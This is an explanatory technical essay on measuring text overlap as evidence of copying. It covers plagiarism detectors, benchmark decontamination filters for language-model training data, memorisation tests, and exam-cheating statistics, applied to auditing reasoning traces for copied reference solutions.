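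When Citron and Ginsparg measured how often authors reuse text, they counted overlaps between papers by different authors only if the papers shared at least 20 fingerprints, or about seven sentences. Restated theorems and occasional quotations can cause smaller overlaps. Since 2011, arXiv has used their method to add public notes to papers with unusually large overlaps, about 250 a month. Some authors have insisted that their papers contained no reused text, but Citron and Ginsparg say the method's safeguards against false positives have proved reliable.

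### When a large group copies

The main objection to frequency cutoffs is that they hide copying by a large group. Suppose 12 students in a class of 100 hand in the same solution, and the teacher runs MOSS with the default cutoff of 10. Every passage in their solution occurs in at least 12 programs, so MOSS treats the whole solution as boilerplate and reports none of the 66 pairs of students who share it. If only 10 students had shared it and nobody else had written anything similar, MOSS could have reported all 45 pairs. A cutoff of 3 can hide copying by as few as four students.

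Large groups do occur, and *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos* (2024) reports that Dolos has a cluster display for this reason. The display can't help, though, if the cutoff has already removed the matches that connect the group.

One reply is that copied solutions are rarely identical in every passage. If each of the 12 students independently rewrites a random fifth of the passages, two of them will share about 64 percent of the solution unchanged. MOSS will ignore the shared passages that still occur in 11 or 12 programs, but the rest, about 40 percent of the solution, will remain visible. Students who tried to hide their copying would then be easier to find than students who copied word for word. In practice, students may all change the same obvious things, such as the comments, which would leave less visible.

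Citron and Ginsparg give a similar reply for research papers. Their rule can miss a passage that at least three groups of authors copied independently, but they say this is rare and that such papers usually contain other, less common copied text.

With its usual cutoff, MOSS leaves out passages that appear in more than ten students' programs, so it would miss 12 identical programs. A teacher can find these by running MOSS a second time with a cutoff larger than the class, keeping the starter code in the base file for both runs. Most of the passages that appear only in the second report will be conventional, but a person has to read them to check. Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, the official MOSS page, also warns that the scores do not prove plagiarism, because the system cannot determine why two programs are similar.

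It also helps to check whether the same students share every passage. Suppose five passages each occur in 12 of the 100 programs. If students chose each passage independently, a given student would have about a one in 40,000 chance (0.12⁵) of writing all five, and the set of students would usually differ from passage to passage. If the same 12 students wrote all five, convention is a poor explanation, unless one passage leads naturally to the next or the 12 had the same tutor.

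## Exclusion lists for training data and reasoning traces

Developers of language models decontaminate their training data by searching it for benchmark questions and deleting the ones they find, because a model may get an inflated score on a question it saw in training. The search also finds stock phrases, legal notices and standard formulas that happen to occur in a benchmark, so developers need a way to ignore common text, as teachers do when they compare student programs.

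### GPT-3's frequency cutoff

In an early example, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI filtered GPT-3's training data. OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words that occurred in both a benchmark and the training data, deleted each matching run with a 200-character window around it, and kept most of the remaining pieces of the document. At first it had deleted the whole document after a single match, but this removed too many long documents. For example, if a Wikipedia article in a test set quoted one line from a book, OpenAI would delete the whole book.

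They also ignored any 13-word run that matched more than ten training documents. Most of these runs were common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate or similar text that they wanted the model to learn. Ten is also the default cutoff in MOSS. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, the documentation for a data-cleaning tool, lists a default n-gram size of 13 and a default number of matches of 10.

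A threshold of ten documents is very low for a training set drawn largely from the web. If 11 websites post the same benchmark question, the question counts as common text and stays in the training data. Brown and colleagues had first removed near-duplicate documents, which helps, but the same question can appear on 11 otherwise different pages.

A cutoff doesn't help with a shared source that occurs only once or twice. In a separate check, Brown and colleagues marked every benchmark item that shared at least one long run of words with the training data. This marked 94 percent of DROP, a reading test in which each question comes with a passage. Every matching document contained the passage but not the questions or answers. The model receives the passage during the test anyway, so having seen it in training hardly counts as cheating.

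### Phi-4's list of allowed phrases

For its Phi-4 model, Microsoft listed phrases that the filter should ignore. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the list contains 13-word runs that are common in Wikipedia and the training set. One is "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", a set of multiple-choice options without punctuation. Another, "b e b a b e c c b d c e d", looks like part of an answer key.

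The filter marks a training text as contaminated if it shares any 13-word run with a benchmark, unless the run is on the list. If the text passes this test, the filter counts the 7-word runs it shares with each benchmark item and divides by the total number of 7-word runs in the shorter of the two. A high ratio also counts as contamination, and the list doesn't apply to this second test. Two questions that share only the line of options above have seven 7-word runs in common. If the shorter question is 30 words long, it has 24 7-word runs, so the ratio is 29 percent.

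That is not far below the 39 percent in the report's example of a real leak. In the training problem, the average weight in a boat rises by 1.8 kg when a man of 71 kg replaces one of 53 kg, and the solver must find the number of oarsmen. The benchmark question gives the number of oarsmen, and the solver must find the new man's weight. Anyone who has read the first problem already knows the answer to the second.

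### Qwen's condition on total overlap

The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes an Alibaba filter that deletes a text only if it finds a shared run of 13 words and the longest common subsequence exceeds 60 percent. Alibaba added the second condition because common mathematical expressions were causing matches. An extra condition can only reduce the number of deletions, so it prevents false positives, although the report says it reduces false negatives.

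The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives a formula for an earlier version. After removing symbols and punctuation, Alibaba deletes a training text s if some test text t satisfies both

LCS(s, t) ≥ 13 and LCS(s, t) ≥ 0.6 × min(|s|, |t|),

where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence and |s| and |t| are the lengths of the texts. If both texts have 60 words, they need at least 36 words in common, in the same order. A shared quadratic formula is no longer enough.

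However, this formula would flag the independent solutions A and B to "Three times a number plus 5 is 20". Without the plus and equals signs, each has 18 words, and their longest common subsequence has 15, which is more than 13 and is 83 percent of the length. The Qwen2.5-Math filter would not flag them because they don't share a run of even eight words. An auditor who borrows the subsequence condition should therefore also require a consecutive run. The run requirement matters even more with long traces, where long subsequences match more easily by chance.

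The Qwen2 report also shows how many matches a plain search for 13-word runs produces. The table gives the share of benchmark items that shared a run with the training data, and the 72-billion-parameter model's scores on all items and on those without a shared run.

| Benchmark | Items flagged | Score on all items | Score on unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 75.0% | 86.0 | 87.0 |
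| MBPP (code) | 29.6% | 80.2 | 79.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.7% | 69.0 | 74.6 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.7% | 93.2 | 92.8 |

Alibaba's researchers concluded that most of the flagged items were false positives, mainly from mathematics and code. The model's scores fit this conclusion, since it solved only about 57 percent of the flagged MATH problems, compared with 74.6 percent of the others, and leaks should have raised its score on the flagged ones. But the flagged problems may be harder, so the comparison can't rule out leaks.

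Some leaks evidently got past the later filter too. Alibaba screened Qwen2.5-Math's pre-training data against MATH, but Wu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word. Their result does not show whether the 60 percent condition caused the leaks.

### How Decon weights a match

The filters for GPT-3 and Phi-4 either count a phrase or ignore it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a tool called Decon that gives common phrases less weight instead. The Allen Institute for AI used it on the data for the later stages of training its Olmo 3 models. It works as follows:

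1. Decon divides each benchmark item into a question, an answer and a passage, if it has all three, and builds an index of their n-grams.
2. It takes n-grams from a training document at regular intervals and looks them up in the index.
3. After a hit, it moves left and right through the document and records every n-gram that matches the same benchmark item. It tolerates small edits but gives up on an item after 11 misses. The result is a cluster of matches.
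4. It calculates how much of the question the cluster contains, with more weight for rare n-grams.
5. If the question score is high enough, it looks for the answer and the passage nearby and combines the scores.

The weighted overlap in step 4 is

O = (sum of idf(x) over the question's n-grams that match) / (sum of idf(x) over all the question's n-grams),

where idf(x) is the inverse document frequency of n-gram x, as in the earlier weighting of formulas. Ettinger and colleagues don't print their formula for the weight. The following example uses a common one, log₁₀(N/n), where N is the number of benchmark items and n is the number that contain the n-gram.

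Suppose there are 10,000 benchmark items, and one of them is "Each of 8 crates holds 37 lanterns. How many are there in total?" It has 13 words, so it has 11 three-word runs. The four runs in "how many are there in total" each occur in 1,000 items, so each has a weight of log₁₀(10,000/1,000), or 1. The other seven occur only in this item, so each has a weight of log₁₀(10,000), or 4. The weights add up to 4 × 1 + 7 × 4 = 32.

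| Phrase that a training document shares | Share of 3-grams | Weighted overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "how many are there in total" | 4/11 = 36% | 4/32 = 12.5% |
| "each of 8 crates holds 37" | 4/11 = 36% | 16/32 = 50% |

Both phrases have six words, but the rare one counts four times as much.

Decon doesn't let extremely common n-grams, which Ettinger and colleagues call "hot", start a cluster. When a hot n-gram matches, Decon moves forward one token at a time until it finds a rarer match or no match. This saves computing time, since a hot n-gram rarely leads to a real leak. Once a rarer n-gram has started a cluster, the hot n-grams next to it still count, but with low weights.

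When an item has only a question and an answer, the question contributes 75 percent of the final score and the answer 25 percent. If there is also a passage, the question contributes 70 percent, the answer 20 percent and the passage 10 percent. The passage has a small share because other documents may have taken it from the same source, as happened with DROP in the check of GPT-3's data. If the question has fewer than 20 different n-grams, some of its share moves to the answer. With eight n-grams, the question's share falls from 75 to 52.5 percent, so a complete match on a short question may not be enough without a match in the answer.

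Ettinger and colleagues write that short texts need stronger matches, but their printed formula for question overlap seems to contradict this. It leaves short matches unchanged and multiplies those of length 50 or more by 0.8, so anyone who copies the method should check the code.

### The cost of filtering harder

A filter that looks for shorter runs of words finds more leaks but also flags more innocent text. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a collection of 11 million math questions written by language models. Only 22 of them shared a run of 13 words with the GSM8K test questions, but about 38,000 shared a run of eight. A developer could delete all 38,000 and lose only 0.35 percent of the collection. For its Qwen2.5-Coder models, Alibaba deleted any training text that shared ten consecutive words with the test data (*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, 2024). False positives can be more serious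 for an auditor, because a flag may lead to an accusation against whoever supplied the traces.

Requiring longer matches also has a drawback, because it can miss contaminated items. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) searched the training data of seven Llama 1 and Pythia models for runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens from 13 benchmarks. For each run length, it estimated how much the matches had helped a model by subtracting the model's score on the unflagged items from its score on the whole benchmark. On almost every benchmark, runs longer than eight tokens missed items that seemed to have raised the score. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9 percent of items had an eight-token match, but only 33.8 percent had a ten-token match. Including the additional items increased the estimated benefit to the largest Llama model.

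Singh and colleagues call a match a false positive if it doesn't seem to help the model, whereas an auditor wants to know whether anyone copied the text. Their estimate is also only a correlation, and they acknowledge that a method that happened to flag easy questions would appear to find useful leaks.

They don't recommend flagging every run of eight, because mathematical word problems often shared meaningless fragments with the training data, such as "a mosaic with chips of". Their preferred measure divides the length of the longest match in each item by the length of the item. With it, they found a significant benefit for 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the three measures that add up all matches. For the Llama models, the best cutoff was about 11 percent of the item on GSM8K and about 20 percent on MATH, so an auditor can't assume one cutoff will suit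 every kind of problem.

Singh and colleagues also tested the reverse of GPT-3's frequency rule. They ignored runs that occurred fewer than a set number of times in the training data, and again missed items that seemed to matter. A single occurrence in a huge collection can therefore be important, which is another reason to ignore only common text.

Ettinger and colleagues later measured the effect of filtering by training one model on 100 billion tokens of filtered data and another on the unfiltered version. Filtering lowered the scores on some benchmarks, including DROP. But it had also removed more than 60,000 of DROP's training examples, so the model may have lost useful training data as well as leaked answers. GSM8K had leaked completely into the unfiltered data, yet the model trained on filtered data scored higher on it, so a correct match doesn't guarantee that the leak helped.

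Comparing meanings instead of words doesn't avoid the trade-off. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) compares several training sets with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. For one set, 8-gram overlap flagged 0.06 percent of the benchmark, while a measure of similarity in meaning flagged 21.34 percent. A version of that measure using a language model flagged 1.0 percent. Many of the additional matches probably share only a topic, so such a measure would work poorly for reasoning traces.

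### What to exclude when comparing traces

These filters look for leaked questions, so an auditor looking for copied solutions has to change what the filters ignore. Decon gives most of the weight to the question and most of the rest to the answer. An audit of traces should give almost no weight to either, because uncopied traces contain them too, and should look for evidence of copying in the steps between them.

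The nearest published model for a trace exclusion list is the filter in *MixtureVitae* (2025), a report on an openly licensed training set. Its developers removed boilerplate, exam instructions and formatting artifacts from the benchmark text before they searched for it. They also removed every 13-word run that occurred in a benchmark's training questions, which left only runs specific to the test questions. A list for traces could have four parts:

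| What to exclude | Example | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The problem statement | "3 m longer than it is wide" | The problem as the model received it |
| The prompt template | "Solve the following math problem step by step" | The template, with the spaces for the problem and the hint left empty |
| Answer-format strings | "Answer:" or `\boxed{}` | The instructions on how to present the answer |
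| Passages frequent in blind traces | "then w² + 3w = 40" | Blind traces of the same problem by the same model |

The template in the table is from Olmo 3, whose prompt also requires the answer to be on the last line after "Answer:". A reference solution written for the same format will also have "Answer:" on its last line.

The auditor should split the text wherever they remove an excluded passage, as Brown and colleagues did with GPT-3's training documents. Joining the text on either side would create n-grams that neither writer wrote. But the auditor shouldn't also remove a 200-character window around the passage, since the sentences next to a restated problem may be the copied ones.

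Deleting passages that are frequent in blind traces can also hide copying. Suppose a trace copies a 16-word sentence that begins with the common phrase "let w be the width". Removing those five words leaves 11, and a detector that requires a run of 13 matching words will miss the copy. Decon's treatment of hot n-grams suggests that the auditor could instead keep the common words in the comparison, but give them a low weight and not let them start a match.

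### Why the frequencies must come from blind traces

Decon weights a phrase by how rare it is across benchmark items. Like the formula counts from arXiv, these weights don't measure how often people write the phrase when solving a particular problem, so the frequencies for the fourth part of the list have to come from traces of that problem.

Auditors already have the suspect traces, but building the exclusion list from phrase counts in those traces can remove the evidence of copying. Suppose a developer supplies 100 traces of one problem, and 30 of them contain the same unusual sentence from the reference solution. With a cutoff of ten traces, the auditor would exclude the sentence as boilerplate and find nothing. MOSS misses copying for the same reason when a large group of students shares a solution.

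Replacing the cutoff with weights doesn't solve this. The table shows the weight of the copied sentence, calculated as log₁₀(N/n) for the suspect traces and log₁₀((N + 1)/(n + 1)) for the blind traces. Adding 1 avoids dividing by zero when no blind trace contains the sentence.

| Suspect traces that copied the sentence | Weight from the 100 suspect traces | Weight from 100 blind traces |
|---|---|---|
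| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.00 |

If the weights come from the suspect traces, a sentence gets less weight the more traces copied it. The last row is realistic for problems that the model can't solve without seeing a solution, since every trace that a developer keeps for those problems may have been exposed to one.

The auditor should generate the blind traces with the same model and template but without the hint. Using the suspect traces that look least like the reference solution as the blind sample would be circular, because it would exclude independent traces that happened to match and make ordinary phrases look rarer than they are. If the model can't solve the problem without the hint, its failed attempts still show how it usually sets up the problem, but they are a poor guide to the later steps.

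An auditor without access to the model can still find some boilerplate by counting how many different problems a phrase appears in, rather than how many traces. If "let me check this result" occurs in traces for 500 different problems, it can't have come from one problem's reference solution. This method finds general habits of style, but it can't identify an equation that everyone writes when solving one particular problem.

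As with student programs, the cutoff for the fourth part should be a share of the blind traces rather than a fixed number, because a share limits how much evidence the auditor can lose with each excluded passage. A passage that occurs in 20 percent of blind traces has a likelihood ratio of at most 5, so a 20 percent cutoff discards only passages that are weak evidence individually. A 1 percent cutoff could discard passages with a ratio of nearly 100.

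Some reference solutions will have almost no text left after these exclusions. *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, had a similar problem. Its researchers needed to know exactly how often each test item occurred in the training data, but very short items matched so many documents that deleting those documents would have removed too much data. The researchers dropped the items instead. An auditor can likewise set aside problems whose reference solutions contain nothing distinctive. The traces for those problems should not count as clean, because the comparison could not have detected copying in them.

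## Why overlap is weak evidence in short-answer tasks

An answer key may contain only a number for a mathematics problem or a letter for a multiple-choice question. Competent solvers will give the same answer without copying. As noted earlier, if the developer keeps only traces that end in the correct answer, a match with the key has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

If the developer also keeps traces with wrong answers, a correct answer is some evidence that the model saw the key. The likelihood ratio is at most 1 divided by the model's accuracy when it has no hint. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tested seven models on problems from AIME, a US school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 84 percent of them, so the ratio for a correct answer is at most 1.2. For Qwen3-0.6B, which solved 16 percent, the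 ratio could be as high as 6.4.

### How often independent solvers agree

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give a formula for how often two independent solvers choose the same answer:

P(same answer) = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the solvers' accuracies and k is the number of possible answers. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong answer, if all wrong answers are equally likely.

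| The two solvers | Four options | Whole number from 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Both guess at random | 25% | 0.1% |
| Both are right half the time | 33% | 25% |
| Both are right 90% of the time | 81.3% | 81.0% |

A matching AIME answer is weak evidence of copying when solvers are usually right. Although guessers almost never agree on a number between 0 and 999, solvers who are right 90 percent of the time agree about as often on AIME answers as on four-option questions, because nearly all of their agreement comes from both being right.

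The formula usually underestimates agreement because it assumes that each solver is right on a random selection of the questions. Solvers tend to find the same questions easy. If two solvers both answer the easy half of a test correctly and miss the other half, each is 50 percent accurate, but they agree on at least half of the questions instead of the predicted quarter.

To compare models fairly, Goel and colleagues subtract the expected agreement from the observed agreement and divide by the most that the difference could be:

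(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from independent solvers and 1 is perfect agreement, two models that are each 90 percent accurate and agree on 85 percent of four-option questions score only 0.20.

### Searching a trace for the correct number

An auditor might search the reasoning trace for the correct answer instead of comparing final answers. Cheng and colleagues did this for AIME, treating the answer as revealed where the correct number first appears on its own in the trace.

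They used the rule to study how one model benefits from another's reasoning. A stronger model worked through each problem, and a weaker one received the first tenth of its trace, then the first two tenths, and so on. When the weaker model had to answer at once, 94.5 percent of its first correct answers came at or after the point where the correct number appeared in the trace. This figure covers only problems that the stronger model solved and the weaker one eventually got right. The weaker model was therefore mostly taking the answer from the trace. When it could continue reasoning, 88.1 percent of its first correct answers came before that point.

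Searching a solver's trace for the correct number gives a false match when that number appears for another reason. The answer to "Three times a number plus 5 is 20" is 5, so a search for a standalone 5 succeeds as soon as the solver writes 3x + 5 = 20. Small numbers also appear as exponents, case numbers and intermediate results. If a long trace contains 60 of the 100 whole numbers below 100, a search for a randomly chosen number in that range will succeed 60 percent of the time. With three-digit answers, a trace that contains 45 of the 900 possible numbers gives a false match only 5 percent of the time.

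Accidental matches probably had little effect on the results of the study by Cheng and colleagues. Such matches would make the answer seem to appear too early, which would raise the 94.5 percent figure and lower the 88.1 percent figure. But if they were common, the correct number would often have appeared well before the weaker models could use it. Instead, those models' accuracy rose closely in step with the number's appearance.

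A stricter rule is to count only statements such as "so the answer is 12" and ignore "3 × 4 = 12". Cheng and colleagues did something similar on two other benchmarks by asking a language model to find the first continuous statement of the complete answer. They checked 100 of its judgments by hand and agreed with all of them. The stricter rule would remove accidental matches, but not the genuine early answers that models also give in blind traces.

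One of those benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. When the weaker models had to answer at once, 64.4 percent of their first correct answers came before the reasoning trace had stated the answer. In those cases, the models must have relied on their own knowledge, guessing or clues in the partial reasoning. A matching letter was therefore weak evidence that a model had copied the answer from the trace.

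### Completing the end of a problem

Short text causes the same difficulty in tests for memorised benchmarks. In one such test, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the beginnings of MATH-500 problems and had it complete them. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this test gives a false positive.

Anand cut each MATH-500 problem after 40, 60 or 80 percent of its words and had seven models continue the text. One version of the test flags a problem if the continuation begins with the missing words, ignoring minor differences in form. Another flags it if the continuation scores at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L against the missing words. The table shows how often the ROUGE-L version flagged problems for three of the models when they received 60 percent of each problem.

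| Words left to complete | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| 9 to 14 | 162 | 22.8% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| 15 to 24 | 105 | 16.2% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

Problems with eight words or fewer left made up 36 percent of the set but accounted for 49 to 73 percent of the flags, depending on the model. This doesn't prove that the flags were wrong, since long endings may also be harder for a model to recite than short ones.

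Anand tested the models on problems they were unlikely to have seen, the 30 from AIME 2025 and the 30 from AIME 2026. When the prompt contained the first 60 percent of a problem, the exact-match test flagged none of the 420 combinations of model and problem, and the ROUGE-L test flagged 2.1 percent. When the prompt contained the first 80 percent, the exact-match test flagged 8.6 percent and the ROUGE-L test flagged 13.1 percent. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and those words may be all that is left to complete after the first 80 percent.

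Three of the models came out after AIME 2025 and may have been trained on its problems. But all seven came out before AIME 2026, and the exact-match test still flagged 6.2 percent at the 80 percent cut on the AIME 2026 problems alone.

With only 60 control problems, a model's true false-positive rate could be as high as about 6 percent even if the test flags none of them. Pooling the seven models lowers this limit to 0.9 percent, but that treats the 420 results as independent. If one model can guess that a problem ends with "Find m+n", the others probably can too, so the pooled rates are less certain than they look.

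The finding at 60 percent supports the result of Wu and colleagues, who used exact matches at that cut. It gives less support to results that use a longer prompt or a ROUGE-L threshold.

### Why removing stock phrases does not help much

Stock phrases seem an obvious cause of these false positives. "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series. Before running the main experiment, Anand predicted that shared style would explain at least 30 percent of the flags on MATH-500 at the 60 percent cutoff.

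To test this, Anand compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. If at least 1 percent of those endings matched the continuation as well as the real one did, shared style could explain the flag. This was true of only 21 percent of the 384 flags. Anand concluded that most flags on short endings arose because each problem's own beginning made its ending predictable. For example, the last words might repeat a quantity that the problem had already defined.

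An exclusion list of stock phrases would therefore not remove most of these matches. Other models' continuations of the same problem are a better guide to what is predictable. Anand grouped the seven models into four families and kept a flag only if the median ROUGE-L score of the models from other families was below 0.5, meaning that most of them could not produce the ending.

| Share of the problem in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all flags | Flags kept | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, all flags | Flags kept |
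|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.0% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 22.6% | 11.4% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 18.2% | 1.8% |

As the prompt got longer, the total number of flags for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost tripled, but the number that survived the comparison hardly changed. One would expect this if the model had memorised a fixed set of problems and was guessing the rest. For all seven models together, the comparison removed about 70 percent of the flags at the 60 percent cut.

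The comparison also removes correct flags when several model families have memorised the same problem, much as MOSS's frequency cutoff hides copying by a large group. For an audit of copied hints, blind traces from the same model are a better comparison.

The test can also miss memorisation. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed 54.6 percent of MATH-500 exactly, but the new model completed only 2.6 percent. Anand suggests that it may have kept the benefit of the leaked problems while losing the ability to recite them, but does not consider this proven.

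### Simple programming assignments

The text of a short program can be predictable. In *Plagiarism Detection Approaches for Simple Introductory Programming Assignments*, Strickroth (2021) ran several detectors on two sets of Java homework. For the simpler assignment, students wrote about 20 lines that used "if" and "else" to return a given piece of text for each of three cases. The 616 submissions form 189,420 pairs, and Strickroth knew of no plagiarism among them.

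The other assignment was a 25-line calculation about paying in instalments. It had 209 submissions, which form 21,736 pairs. Tutors had identified 63 of these pairs as copied and confirmed this by interviewing the students. The table shows how many pairs each tool scored as at least 80 percent similar.

| Tool | Calculation, all pairs | Calculation, known copies | "If" and "else", all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
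| JPlag | 190 | 59 | 1,000 |
| Plaggie | 90 | 46 | 52,209 |
| Edit distance | 43 | 36 | 79,165 |
| SIM | 31 | 27 | 290 |
| MOSS | 17 | 14 | 15 |

Edit distance is the number of characters that must be added or deleted to turn one program into another, here after removing comments and ignoring differences in spacing and capitalisation. On the calculation assignment, 84 percent of the pairs that scored above the threshold were known copies. On the simpler assignment, 42 percent of all pairs, or 79,165, scored above the same threshold. Even if some of those students did copy, the list is too long for a teacher to use.

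JPlag and MOSS listed far fewer pairs partly because they stop at 1,000 and 250 results, respectively. All 1,000 of JPlag's pairs scored at least 80 percent, so many more pairs probably scored that high. MOSS may also have benefited from its default frequency cutoff.

The tutors had used Plaggie and edit distance to help find the known copies, so those copies are not an independent check. Strickroth does not calculate false-positive rates, because even a person often can't tell whether two such programs are copies or just very similar. This became common at about 80 percent similarity on the calculation assignment, and it began much earlier on the simpler one.

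In *Sensitivity Preservation and Precision of Plagiarism Detection Engines for Modified Short Programs*, Ryman, Imbrie and Kastner (2022) avoided this difficulty by making the copies themselves. They collected 30 Python programs from GitHub, each at most 50 lines long, that implemented quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. They then copied five of the programs, disguised the copies in various ways and recorded how the detectors ranked them.

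For each copied program, they took the score of its match with the original, subtracted the score of its best match with an unrelated program, and divided the difference by the score of an undisguised copy. A result of 1 means that the detector found no similarity to unrelated programs, and 0 means that an unrelated program scored as high as the original.

For verbatim copies, the average was 0.69 with MOSS and 0.70 with JPlag, so the best innocent match scored about 30 percent as high as a copy. MOSS ranked one innocent pair above two of the five verbatim copies. When the researchers reordered independent parts of the copied programs, the MOSS average fell to −0.05, so an unrelated program looked slightly more similar to the copy than the original did.

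Five copies are too few to rank the detectors reliably. Some of the "unrelated" programs may also share a source, because many people learn quicksort from the same textbooks and tutorials. But teachers and auditors face the same problem, so the result is just as relevant to them.

Another option is to look at how the student produced the program. *Detecting Plagiarism in Short Solutions of Programming Exercises* (2018) notes that rigid requirements and detailed hints lead many students to submit identical solutions without plagiarizing. It proposes checking submission time, total editing time and number of edits instead of the text. For reasoning traces, the closest equivalent is a record of the prompts, which auditors often don't have.

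Strickroth suggests another remedy, which is to look for unusual errors that two programs share. Examiners have used this idea for decades.

### Why exam statistics focus on wrong answers

Two good students will agree on most of a multiple-choice test because they both know the answers. Zopluoglu (2019), in *Computation of the Response Similarity Index M4 in R*, gives an example from a public set of exam results in which two examinees were both right on 40 of 56 questions and both wrong on three. For independent examinees of their ability, the probability of a result at least this extreme was 0.557, so the agreement was not suspicious.

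The K-index, which the US testing organisation ETS has used, therefore counts only shared wrong answers, as Holland (1996) explains in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*. Suppose the source, the examinee from whom the other may have copied, gave W wrong answers, and the suspect gave the same wrong answer on w of those questions. The index is the probability of at least w such matches by chance:

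K = Σ C(W, j) pʲ (1 − p)^(W − j), summed from j = w to j = W,

where p is the chance that an independent examinee would give the source's wrong answer to a question, and C(W, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions from W. *Holland K Index and K Variants for Forensics*, a page by a testing company, uses the example of a source with 20 wrong answers and a suspect who shares 18 of them. If p is one third, the probability of at least 18 matches is about 1 in 4.4 million.

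Wollack's omega, another widely used statistic, includes right answers but compares the total number of matches with what one would expect:

ω = (observed matches − expected matches) / standard error.

Examiners calculate the expected number of matches by estimating how likely someone of the suspect's ability is to choose each of the source's answers. Suppose the source has 30 right and 10 wrong answers, and an independent examinee has a 90 percent chance of matching each right answer and a 20 percent chance of matching each wrong one. The expected number of matches is 27 + 2 = 29, with a standard error of about 2.07. A suspect who copied everything would have 40 matches, which gives an omega of 5.3. Of the 11 matches above the expected number, eight come from wrong answers.

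If the source had answered all 40 questions correctly, the expected number of matches would be 36, and copying every answer would give an omega of only 2.1, well below the threshold of about 3.1 that examiners need to flag no more than one in 1,000 innocent pairs. If an independent solver were certain to give every correct answer, as when a developer keeps only correct traces, the observed and expected matches would be equal and the standard error would be zero, so omega would be undefined.

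Sunbul and Yormaz (2018), in *Investigating the Performance of Omega Index According to Item Parameters*, found a similar effect in simulated 80-question exams where the copier took 20 answers from the source. Omega usually detected the copying when the copied questions were hard. When they were easy and separated strong from weak examinees well, it detected none of the copying in some combinations of able copiers and able sources.

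The K-index has the same weakness in a more extreme form. Lewis and Thayer (1998), in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*, point out that it cannot detect copying from someone with no wrong answers. A reference solution is supposed to have none, so an auditor who relies on shared errors can find copying only from reference solutions that contain mistakes, such as a misprint in an intermediate step.

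The US bar exam can also create informative matches by giving neighbouring examinees different versions of the test, since a copied answer may then be right for one and wrong for the other. One of the four measures that Wollack and Albanese (2016) describe in *How to Keep Cheaters from Passing the Bar Exam* counts identical answers to questions whose correct answers differ between the two versions. Giving a model a deliberately wrong hint creates informative matches in the same way, but an auditor can't add hints to existing traces.

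### Language models often share mistakes

Counting shared errors works well if independent solvers rarely make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | Same wrong answer, measured |
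|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, four options | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face, mostly ten options | 349 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

More options lowered the agreement, but by much less than random choice would predict. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong on a benchmark of Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, often because that option was attractive.

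These rates weaken the evidence in the K-index example. Suppose two models miss the same 20 questions and give the same wrong answer on 18 of them. If they choose between three wrong options at random, the probability of this much agreement is about 1 in 4.4 million. If they agree 60 percent of the time, as on HELM, the probability rises to about 1 in 280, even if the questions are otherwise independent. An auditor who compared a few thousand innocent pairs would expect to find several like this.

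A single shared error is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a blind trace also misses half of the questions the reference misses, and chooses the same wrong option in 60 percent of those cases, it will repeat the reference's error on 30 percent of the questions the reference misses. A shared error then multiplies the odds of copying by at most about 3.3, compared with about 49 in the earlier example with 50 equally likely false values.

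This calculation needs both the chance that the second model is wrong and the chance that it makes the same mistake, and published measures combine them differently. Kim and colleagues consider only questions that both models missed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also includes questions that only one model missed. If two models each miss 20 percent of the questions, both miss the same 10 percent, and they give the same wrong answer on 6 percent, the first measure is 60 percent and the second is 20 percent.

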